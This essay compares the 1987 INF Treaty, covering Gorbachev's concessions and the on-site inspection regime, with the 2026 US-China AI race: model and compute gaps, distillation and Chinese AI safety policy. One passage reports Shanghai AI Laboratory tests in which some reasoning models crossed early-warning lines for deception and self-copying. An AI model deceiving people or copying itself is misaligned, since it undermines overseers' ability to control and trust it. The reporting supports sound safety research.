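A Soviet text from after Reykjavik, in the National Security Archive, lists among the Americans' mistakes their belief that they could exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race. Some of that may be bravado, but it shows that Soviet officials didn't all talk about their economy as Gorbachev did in early October.

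### Gorbachev and the people around him

The case for Gorbachev's own importance is that he repeatedly did what the Soviet system would not have done without him, and what it is difficult to imagine Chernenko doing. He rejected Akhromeyev's instructions before Reykjavik. He dropped the demand that an INF agreement be tied to limits on SDI. He kept his top military officer out of the room while he traded away the Oka missile, and officials threatened officers who complained with party discipline.

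Gorbachev's reasons went beyond the balance of forces. In the same diary entry of January 1986, Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race almost no matter what, because he believed that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. That belief would have made unequal cuts easier to accept. Gassert and colleagues add that Gorbachev and Reagan had learned to trust each other, but note that this trust would not have grown unless both sides had an interest in it.

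When Gorbachev proposed to remove nuclear missiles from Europe, some of his generals already had military reasons to agree. In 1968 and 1972, a research institute of the Soviet General Staff had studied how an invasion of Western Europe would go if both sides used nuclear weapons. Soviet plans assumed that the troops would advance 150 km a day. The studies found that they would advance less than 50, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s, the planners understood that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, but they could not say so openly because party doctrine required victory.

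Much of the evidence about Gorbachev's motives comes from Gorbachev, Chernyaev and others who admired what he did and had good reason to stress his vision. Chernyaev later decided that the January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons had been mainly propaganda by the military. Gorbachev let the deal on intermediate-range missiles collapse at Reykjavik, and by February 1987, four months later, his beliefs were the same but his judgment of what he could get had changed. He hoped that a quick treaty on these missiles would lead to one halving strategic weapons in 1988, while Reagan was still president. The strategic treaty, START, was not signed until 1991.

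Gorbachev also needed an American partner. An essay in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that Reagan's ambition and Nitze's skill in handling the Washington bureaucracy were as essential as Gorbachev's wish to reduce nuclear weapons. Reagan needed a success after Iran-Contra, and in the autumn of 1987 he overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads.

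### The protesters

By 1983 the Krefeld Appeal, a petition that asked the West German government to withdraw its support for the new American missiles, had five million signatures. Western European protesters did not stop the deployment. They may even have delayed a treaty by giving Moscow a reason to wait, if it was counting on them to succeed.

Their influence on Western governments is easier to see. Leaders who wanted the missiles had to show voters that they also wanted to get rid of them, and the zero option did that. When Gorbachev accepted it in 1987, they could hardly withdraw it. Geoffrey Howe, Thatcher's foreign secretary, told his West German counterpart that February that he had reservations about the zero option, but that NATO could not reject it while the dual-track decision stood. A White House memorandum from that autumn, as summarised by the National Security Archive, reported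 that people in Britain, West Germany, Italy and France viewed Gorbachev more favourably than Reagan.

Public opinion mattered in Moscow too, because Gorbachev wanted to win over Europeans for the sake of his reforms and his wider diplomacy. One argument that Yakovlev and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, made for the decision of February 1987 was that it would repair the Soviet Union's image in Europe after the country resumed nuclear tests. A month later Thatcher told Gorbachev in Moscow that the Soviet army's size, and its record in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, frightened Europeans. He kept bringing this up in the Politburo afterwards. There is little sign, however, that the protest movement itself forced him into the decision.

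### Whether Moscow had lost the race

McGuire's best evidence comes from the days before Reykjavik. Gorbachev told the Politburo that if the Soviet Union refused to give way on some long-held positions, it would end up in an arms race "beyond our strength". "We will lose," he said, because the country was already at its limit. Holloway quotes this from Chernyaev's notes, and the statement comes close to the belief McGuire attributes to Moscow.

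But Gorbachev was talking about a new stage of the arms race, and he had just said that the main goal was to prevent it. Nobody at the meeting seems to have thought that the Soviet Union had already lost the existing race. In a background paper for the summit, Soviet officials rated the two countries' strategic nuclear forces as technically equal and their ground-based missile defences as about level. They put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based defences, but they expected full-scale deployment of such defences only after 2010, which gave Moscow more than twenty years to find an answer. The officials may have overrated their own side, but Soviet negotiators worked from these estimates.

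The history of SDI also fits poorly with McGuire's view that American progress in missile defence helped convince Gorbachev that he couldn't keep up. At Reykjavik, when Gorbachev still feared SDI, he refused to sign a treaty on the European missiles without limits on SDI. He signed one after his fear had faded. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the change to Soviet scientists who doubted that the system would ever work, and to the confidence Gorbachev had gained from two meetings with Reagan. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) reports that his scientists had already told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat such defences cheaply. The INF Treaty did nothing to restrain SDI, so a leader desperate to stop it would have had little reason to sign.

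McGuire could answer that dropping the demand for limits on SDI was itself a sign of weakness. The Soviet Union did make most of the concessions in 1987, and it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Gorbachev complained to Shultz that the Americans were squeezing as much out of him as they could. A stronger Soviet Union would probably have insisted on better terms, and Gorbachev's worries about the economy probably made him more willing to make concessions for an agreement.

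The treaty removed the missiles Gorbachev feared most and, he hoped, opened a path to a larger treaty. He kept almost all of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which could still destroy the United States. The documents support McGuire's claim that Gorbachev doubted whether his country could afford to continue the arms race. They give much less support to the idea that Moscow had accepted defeat, and they suggest that a different general secretary under the same pressure might have gone on refusing. The success of a policy of pressing a rival until it gives up therefore depends partly on who leads the rival.

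It also relies on noticing when the rival has changed its mind, which American intelligence found hard. On 24 November 1987, two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, sent senior officials a memorandum on Gorbachev's plans. He thought the Soviet reforms were a breathing space before a further increase in military power, and that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages. By then Gorbachev had agreed to give up the SS-20, the Oka and every other Soviet missile in their class.

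## Whether China's position resembles the Soviet Union's

In 1987 the Soviet Union matched the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev doubted that it could afford the next stage of the arms race. China's position in late 2026 is closer to the reverse. Its AI models are months behind the best American ones and it has far fewer chips, but its economy is much healthier than the Soviet Union's was, and its leaders show little sign of thinking they have lost the AI race.

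### The American lead in models

By most recent estimates, the best Chinese models perform about as well as the best American models released four to nine months earlier.

One of the best-documented estimates comes from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It works out each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from the right and wrong answers. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty.

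On CAISI's ability scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. But DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two sets of tasks that aren't public, so that developers could not have trained their models on the questions. The choice of test makes a large difference:

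| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, not public | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, not public | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

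Both models score near the maximum in mathematics, so that test can hardly separate them. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That figure calls for caution, because models that differ by 3 points on one test can differ by 39 on another.

The countries also look close on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model there by more than 300 points. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the gap had nearly closed by March 2026. But the votes measure which answers people prefer, and most voters couldn't judge which model is better at finding a flaw in a bank's software.

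Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight models with closed ones. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind, while open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

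In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and compared it to the best American models. McGuire told Froman that American and British government testers had put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking. He concluded that China was staying six to eight months behind the United States.

All these estimates cover models that companies have released. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger or smaller.

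### The American lead in chips

The gap in compute is much wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that it had about 7 per cent as much computing capacity as the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

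They began with satellite photographs. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the machines inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for large numbers of AI chips. At three of them, coloured smears around the fans in the photographs, or other signs, suggested that the equipment was running.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips Horinger probably contained, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, so Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

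The estimate for Horinger has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the American site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 in early 2028, when another building should open.

Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, because a country can spread its chips over many buildings. Estimates of the national gap are somewhat smaller. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times.

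The gap in chip production is wider than either figure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap in total computing power is probably smaller because Chinese companies also use American chips. Somala and Bye think Huawei will improve substantially but is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, because export controls restrict its main ways of expanding.

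### How China stays close with fewer chips

Doubling a company's chips less than doubles the speed of its research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The rest of the national advantage comes from having more large companies and from running models for customers, which brings in money but does not directly produce a better model.

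Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, in which a company sends another model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. McGuire agrees that the practice is widespread but says it can replace only part of the training process. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, and that analysts also credited the companies' efficiency.

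If Chinese companies keep up mainly by copying, they can stay close behind but will struggle to overtake, because they would have nobody ahead of them to copy. The gap might then grow if Washington could stop the copying, as McGuire hopes. If the companies keep up mainly by using chips well, they might respond to tighter controls by using chips even better. Parrack points out that China could erase much of the American lead overnight if it stole a leading model's weights, since American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state.

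### Economic strain

The Soviet economy was barely growing in the mid-1980s, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 cut the country's export earnings. The CIA estimated that defence took around 15 per cent of the country's output. China's economy has officially been growing by about 5 per cent a year, and its official military budget is below 2 per cent of output. Outside estimates of its military spending are higher, but still far below the Soviet share.

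China's serious economic problems, including a long property slump, heavily indebted local governments and an ageing population, probably make AI more attractive to its leaders. The Soviet Union had to keep paying to maintain its missiles, but an AI model that works well can earn money or make a factory more productive. In August 2025 the Chinese government adopted a plan called "AI Plus" to spread the technology through most of the economy by 2030.

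Chinese AI companies are under more strain than the state is. Brookings describes them, especially the newer ones, as short of both chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 and have since raised that figure. But Alibaba's plan costs about $18 billion a year, around a thousandth of China's annual output. The Chinese government could find more money for its companies much more easily than Gorbachev could, though it would have more trouble finding chips than money.

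### Whether China expects to catch up

McGuire writes that China believes it can close the gap, and official policy supports his claim. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Beijing has not abandoned that goal.

The people who build the models sound less confident. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported in January that Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. A government could still think a one-in-five chance of such a large prize worth pursuing. Chinese companies also have a reason to stress their difficulties, since they want more help from the state.

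China might also define success differently. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of their constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. China already installs more industrial robots than the United States. If Chinese leaders share Mallaby's view that using AI may matter more than leading in models, they could think they were doing well even as the American lead in models grew. This is a problem for McGuire's plan, which depends on that lead making them lose hope.

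### What Chinese strategists take from the Soviet case

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) strategists whom McGuire cites on the Soviet decline describe arms control as a "struggle". The word sounds more hostile in English than in Chinese. The Communist Party uses it for almost any long contest, including its campaigns against corruption and poverty, so an officer who applies it to arms control may expect hard bargaining without ruling out a deal.

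In a January 2013 speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019, Xi Jinping blamed the Soviet collapse on ideological confusion. He said Soviet people had come to reject Lenin, Stalin and their own party's history, and the party had lost control of the army. The published passage does not mention missiles or treaties, but it makes Gorbachev's record an unlikely model for a Chinese leader. Gorbachev got the INF Treaty by overruling his generals and giving up more than he received, and the Soviet Union dissolved four years later. Historians don't generally think the treaty caused the collapse, but a Chinese official who proposed a similar bargain would have to explain why it would end differently.

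Tong Zhao, a Chinese specialist on nuclear policy who used to work in Beijing, reported in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* (2018) that many Chinese strategists regard arms control as power politics. He often heard the view in Beijing that Russia and the United States had both secretly prepared to leave the treaty long before it ended. When Americans cite the treaty as a model, their Chinese counterparts may therefore see it as an example of great-power hypocrisy.

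China has also refused to join such a treaty. Yang Jiechi, then its top diplomat, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2019 that China opposed extending the INF Treaty to more countries because it developed its forces strictly for defence. China had a military reason too, since most of its missiles were of the kind the treaty banned.

Beijing has taken a similar line on nuclear warheads. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who ran the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans first came down to China's level. *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (Zhao 2020) cites estimates that China then had fewer than 300 operational warheads and the United States about 3,800. Zhao writes that China would have accepted parity but the United States would not. By November 2025 China's arsenal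 had roughly doubled. A Chinese government white paper that month repeated that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first.

This history supports McGuire's claim that a trailing China will not freeze its position, but it fits less well with his remedy. Zhao warns that it would be too politically damaging for Chinese leaders to look as if they started arms talks under American pressure, so no progress is possible while relations are very hostile. Tighter export controls could make Beijing want a deal more but also make it harder to ask for one.

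Zhao also thinks that much Chinese scepticism comes from inexperience. Many Chinese experts worry that inspectors would spy, and that the more advanced country could cheat without being caught. He suggests inviting these experts to watch the mock inspections used to train American inspectors. He also proposes a treaty that would count several kinds of weapon together. China had more land-based missiles of medium and intermediate range, and the United States had more long-range weapons, but the two countries had similar totals of the launchers he would count. A single limit could therefore cover both without requiring either to accept an inferior position.

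China accepted military limits in 1997, when it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to reduce forces near their shared borders, with inspections. The agreement shows that Chinese leaders don't object to arms control in principle. But relations with Moscow had become friendly by then, so it isn't evidence that they would accept arms control with a rival.

### Chinese concern about AI

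Chinese leaders have spoken about the dangers of AI for years. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. In September 2025 a safety framework published under the guidance of China's internet regulator listed loss of control among the risks, and said that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

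Chinese researchers also test for extreme risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, deception and a model's ability to copy itself. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers it considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception or self-copying, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results are mainly evidence that Chinese scientists take seriously the same dangers that their American colleagues do.

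China also wants a say in international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The proposal gives as much weight to helping poorer countries use AI as to safety, and China would gain influence by hosting the organisation. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. This may reflect real concern, but a country in second place would also want the leader to make that promise.

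None of this has stopped Chinese companies from building more powerful models. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing ahead while voicing concern. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. If so, Beijing has so far judged that the benefits outweigh the danger of someone misusing a model it can't recall. American companies have also kept racing despite their own warnings, so China's behaviour doesn't show that its concern is insincere. A leader who wanted to act on Chinese statements about keeping AI under human control could still use them, as Gorbachev used the Soviet generals' disarmament plan of 1986.

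### Signs of a change in Beijing

In February 1987, outsiders could see that Gorbachev had stopped demanding limits on American missile defence, although they could not read Yakovlev's memorandum or the notes of the Politburo meeting that followed. The closest Chinese equivalent would be to negotiate limits on AI without asking Washington to relax its export controls. Beijing would be giving up its main complaint to get an agreement, which would be much stronger evidence that it wanted one than another statement about human control.

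Restraint at home would be stronger evidence still. For example, the Chinese authorities might stop a leading company from publishing a model's weights because the model had failed a test for biological risk, and explain which test it failed and why. A ban that applied only to foreign users would be ambiguous, because Beijing might want to keep a good model to itself. A slowdown in training would also be ambiguous, because the company might have run out of chips.

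China could take smaller steps earlier, such as sending technical experts with real authority to the talks or accepting an invitation like Zhao's to watch a practice inspection. Zhao thinks Xi's personal endorsement would be critical to encourage debate among Chinese experts and to overcome resistance in the bureaucracy. Articles in PLA journals saying that arms control had made the Soviet Union safer would suggest that the debate had begun.

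The timing of any change in Beijing's position would also help show why it changed. If McGuire is right, Beijing will change its position only after the American lead has grown well beyond eight months, and its negotiators will mainly want limits on American models. If fear of a shared danger is enough, as MIRI hopes, Beijing could change its position while the gap is still small, perhaps after a serious accident, and would have reason to restrict Chinese models too.

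## How the two sides checked that the missiles were gone

Many Chinese experts worry that foreign inspectors would spy, and Soviet leaders had the same worry for most of the Cold War. American negotiators began proposing inspections on Soviet soil in the 1950s, but Moscow either refused or offered fewer than they would accept. In 1963 the two countries gave up on banning all nuclear tests because they couldn't agree on the number of inspections. In the 1970s they checked the SALT and Anti-Ballistic Missile agreements entirely by national technical means, such as satellites, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*.

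Soviet policy on inspections changed under Gorbachev. In September 1986 the Soviet Union joined an agreement in Stockholm that let small foreign teams inspect large military exercises. A month later, at Reykjavik, Gorbachev agreed in principle to intrusive inspections for missiles. Reagan answered Soviet promises with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". When he used it again at the signing of the INF Treaty, Gorbachev told him that Reagan repeated it at every meeting.

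The treaty set up five kinds of inspection. Harahan (2019) describes them in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history he completed in 1993 for the American agency that ran the inspections.

| Inspection | What the inspectors checked | When | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The declared missiles and equipment at each site | July and August 1988 | 10 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles, launchers and equipment | July 1988 to May 1991 | 20 |
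| Close-out | That a site had stopped all work on the banned missiles | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure | 10 |
| Short-notice | Declared sites and former sites | 20 a year at first, falling to 10, until 2001 | 10 |
| Portal monitoring | Shipments leaving one factory in each country | Day and night, until 2001 | 30 |

### Declaring every missile

When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, their governments exchanged data on every missile and launcher it covered, and on every site that held or serviced them. Inspectors started from this data. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites on its own territory and in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States declared 31, at home and in five Western European countries. For each missile base, the data included map coordinates, the number of missiles and launchers, and a diagram of the boundary.

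The two governments updated the data when the treaty took effect and every six months afterwards. Between updates, they sent each other notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. For example, a government had to give 30 days' notice before it began destroying a group of missiles, and report each missile's journey within 48 hours after it ended.

The treaty required each missile, until it was destroyed, to be at a declared site, inside a declared deployment area or in transit between them. An SS-20 anywhere else would have been a violation even if the Soviet Union had reported its total correctly. An American satellite photograph of one missile outside these places could therefore be evidence of cheating, without anyone having to count the rest.

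### The first visits

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the US Marine Corps landed in Moscow with the first American inspection team on 1 July 1988. The United States had announced his arrival but had not said which site he wanted to inspect. Kelley waited the required four hours and then named the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Belarus. The Soviets had nine hours to get him there. The inspection began at 4.01 the next morning and took about eight of the 24 hours the rules allowed.

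A military base contains much that is unrelated to the treaty, so the negotiators needed a rule about where inspectors could look. The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, based this rule mainly on size. Inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or container if it was large enough to hold a banned missile, a missile stage or a launcher. They could look at and measure only the outside of anything smaller. In the summer of 1988, one American and one Soviet team measured samples of each other's missiles so that later inspectors would all use the same dimensions.

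Inspectors could not take photographs. If they found something they could not explain, they asked their hosts to photograph it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than the ones in the official photographs. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted them, recalled that they asked logical questions and made no accusations.

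In two months American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections and Soviet teams carried out 31. The American inspections covered every declared Soviet site except the missile factory at Votkinsk, which had its own arrangements. American planners expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for the effort.

### Watching the destruction

Under the treaty, neither side could destroy a missile unless the other side's inspectors were there. The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations between 1988 and 1991.

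| Missile | Number destroyed | How and where |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 654 | 72 launched from Chita and Kansk in Siberia; the rest mostly blown up at Kapustin Yar |
| SS-12 and SS-23 | 957 | Mostly blown up at Saryozek in Kazakhstan |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 | Cut up at Lesnaya in Belarus |
| SSC-X-4 | 80 | Cut up at Jelgava in Latvia |
| Pershing II and Pershing IA | 403 | Rocket motors burned in Texas and Colorado, and the casings crushed |
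| BGM-109G | 443 | Cut up in Arizona |

Launching a missile was a cheap way to get rid of it, but the launch could also have served as a test. The protocol on elimination therefore barred the owner from collecting flight data, except what was needed for safety, and from using the missile as a target for missile defences. An inspector looked at each missile just before launch to confirm its type.

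Each side could also disable up to 15 missiles and put them on display. The National Air and Space Museum in Washington has an SS-20 standing next to a Pershing II.

The United States burned its last Pershing II on 6 May 1991. The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 five days later, according to the US State Department's account of the treaty.

### Going back to look again

Destroying the declared missiles would have achieved little if either government could secretly move others to the same bases, so the treaty also set rules for closing a base. The owner had to remove the missiles and demolish the special shelters that had housed them. The remains of the foundations had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had seen them. The other side then had 60 days to carry out a close-out inspection.

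Closed bases were still subject to short-notice inspections. Each side could make 20 of these inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. No more than half of a year's inspections could be in any one of the allied countries that had hosted missiles, so Moscow could not use its whole quota in West Germany.

Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of a visit but named the site only after they had landed. Within an hour of learning which site it was, the host country had to stop any banned missiles or equipment from leaving. Once at the site, the inspectors could post people at the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry what they were looking for. A government hiding missiles at a declared base would have had to be ready to move them at almost any time, with satellites overhead.

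### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Votkinsk, a city in the western foothills of the Urals, was closed to foreigners. Its factory had assembled the SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not ban. During the negotiations, the Soviet delegation said it meant to keep building a missile with a stage that looked like one of the SS-20's. The treaty allowed one such stage, provided it was not interchangeable with the SS-20's.

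The SS-25's first stage closely resembled the SS-20's. Both missiles left the factory in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railway wagons. A banned SS-20 would have looked much like a permitted SS-25 in a satellite image or to a guard at the gate. The Soviet Union might then have built new SS-20s and kept them among its SS-25s.

The difference was inside the canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to be able to detect a difference of 20 centimetres without taking the missile out. They worked as follows:

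1. Before a large shipment reached the gate, Soviet officials declared whether it contained a missile.
2. The Americans measured the vehicle. If it was too small to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, they let it go.
3. If it was large enough but supposedly held no missile, Soviet officials had to show them that this was true.
4. If it did hold a missile, the Americans measured the canister and could X-ray it to find the length and diameter of the second stage.
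5. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile inside.

The X-ray machine mattered because opening eight canisters a year was a weak check on its own. If the factory shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three. With the X-ray machine, inspectors could check all 80.

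CargoScan, an X-ray machine for railway wagons, caused the inspectors' worst dispute in these years. A cable pulled the wagon through a shed, between an X-ray source and a detector. The Americans had the machine ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures, the rules for operating it and the storage of its magnetic tapes. The last objection suggests that they feared the Americans would take home pictures of a missile still in service.

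On 1 March a wagon left the factory carrying a missile, and Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan it. It stood in a building in the American compound for eight days. The Soviet side opened the canister for the inspectors to look inside, but on 9 March they took the missile away unscanned and sent out two more. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the factory and agreed on new procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of the month, 20 months after the Americans had arrived at the gate.

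Up to 30 inspectors lived at Votkinsk at a time. Most worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, and they had to ask a day in advance to leave their compound of about one hectare. They got on well with their hosts, and at least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. They had much less to find, because the United States was not building a missile that could be mistaken for a Pershing. The factory still made other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. Inspectors measured any cargo large enough to be a Pershing II's first stage, and chose not to install an X-ray machine. Magna was included mainly because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors at its own factory unless it could send inspectors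 to an American one.

### Satellites and a commission

Inspectors saw only the sites they visited, so each country relied on national technical means, such as satellites, to check everything else. The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding missiles from them, though both could still use ordinary shelters.

The treaty also made the satellites more useful. Up to six times a year, the United States could name a base for mobile intercontinental missiles such as the SS-25. The Soviet Union then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles out on their launchers. It had to leave them in view until twelve hours after the request. This right lasted at most three years.

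At former SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s, inspectors could also hold radiation detectors against the outside of a canister. An SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons than an SS-25's single warhead.

To handle disputes, the treaty created a Special Verification Commission, which met whenever either side asked. It began work in Geneva in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on practical questions, such as how to measure a missile or patrol a factory fence. In December 1989 it produced a long agreement on procedures. Its members were diplomats from the two governments, and it had no neutral chairman and no power to rule that either side had cheated. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the commission's later failure that governments should bring suspicions to such a body early and in private, before their public positions harden.

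### Why missiles were easier to check than most weapons

A ban is easier to check than a numerical limit. If a treaty allows 100 missiles and a satellite photographs one, nobody can tell from the picture whether it is the fiftieth or the hundred and first. The INF Treaty was a ban, so after May 1991 a single working SS-20 would have proved a violation.

The negotiators nearly lost this advantage. Under the Reykjavik terms, the Soviet Union would have kept about 33 SS-20s in Asia, which would have given it a legal reason to keep trained crews, spare parts, repair shops and perhaps a production line. Inspectors would have had to work out whether these supported 33 missiles or 60. Gorbachev removed that problem in July 1987 when he decided to give up the missiles in Asia.

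The ban on flight tests also helped. A ballistic missile produces a bright plume at launch and flies for hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so satellites and radar can follow it. A government might have hidden a few missiles in a tunnel, but it couldn't have tested them or trained their crews realistically without a serious risk of being seen. After some years, its generals would have had reason to doubt that the missiles still worked.

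The Soviet Union would have gained little from hiding some of its missiles. In 1988 it had thousands of other warheads that could reach the same targets in Europe, so a few dozen secret SS-20s would have added almost nothing to its strength. If they had been discovered, Gorbachev would have lost the better relations with the West that he had made concessions to get. The inspectors therefore needed to be able to catch a large violation, but missing a small one would not have been a disaster.

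Cruise missiles were harder to check because they were small and flew low. Their naval versions also remained legal, and the treaty allowed these to be tested from land if the launcher was fixed in place and used only for testing.

### Warheads and undeclared sites

Nobody checked what happened to the nuclear warheads. The owner could remove them before destroying a missile and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, adapt them for weapons the treaty did not cover. The United States rebuilt the Pershing II's warheads as bombs for aircraft.

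Both governments had reasons to leave the warheads out. A warhead is far smaller than a missile and easier to hide, and an inspector who examined one closely enough to be sure it was real might learn how it worked. The negotiators instead counted every SS-20 as three warheads, whatever was inside it. The two countries could therefore show each other that the missiles were gone, but not that they had fewer nuclear explosives than before.

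Undeclared sites were the other large gap. Inspectors could visit only places on the list, and only within the boundaries drawn on the diagrams. If American analysts suspected that a warehouse 50 km from the nearest declared base held missiles, they could watch it by satellite and complain to the commission, but they could not send a team. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, said in 1988 that this was "not an anytime/anywhere regime, certainly not for INF".

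American intelligence agencies had disagreed about how many SS-20s existed, and some of their estimates were well above the number Moscow declared. Inspectors could confirm that the declared missiles were at the listed sites, but they couldn't prove that the list was complete.

In 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. None of these missiles were in the Soviet data. Moscow said that it had handed them over before signing the treaty, so they were no longer Soviet. Washington considered this bad faith at the least. American teams had visited declared sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988, but those visits had not revealed the missiles.

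### How Washington gave up its own demand

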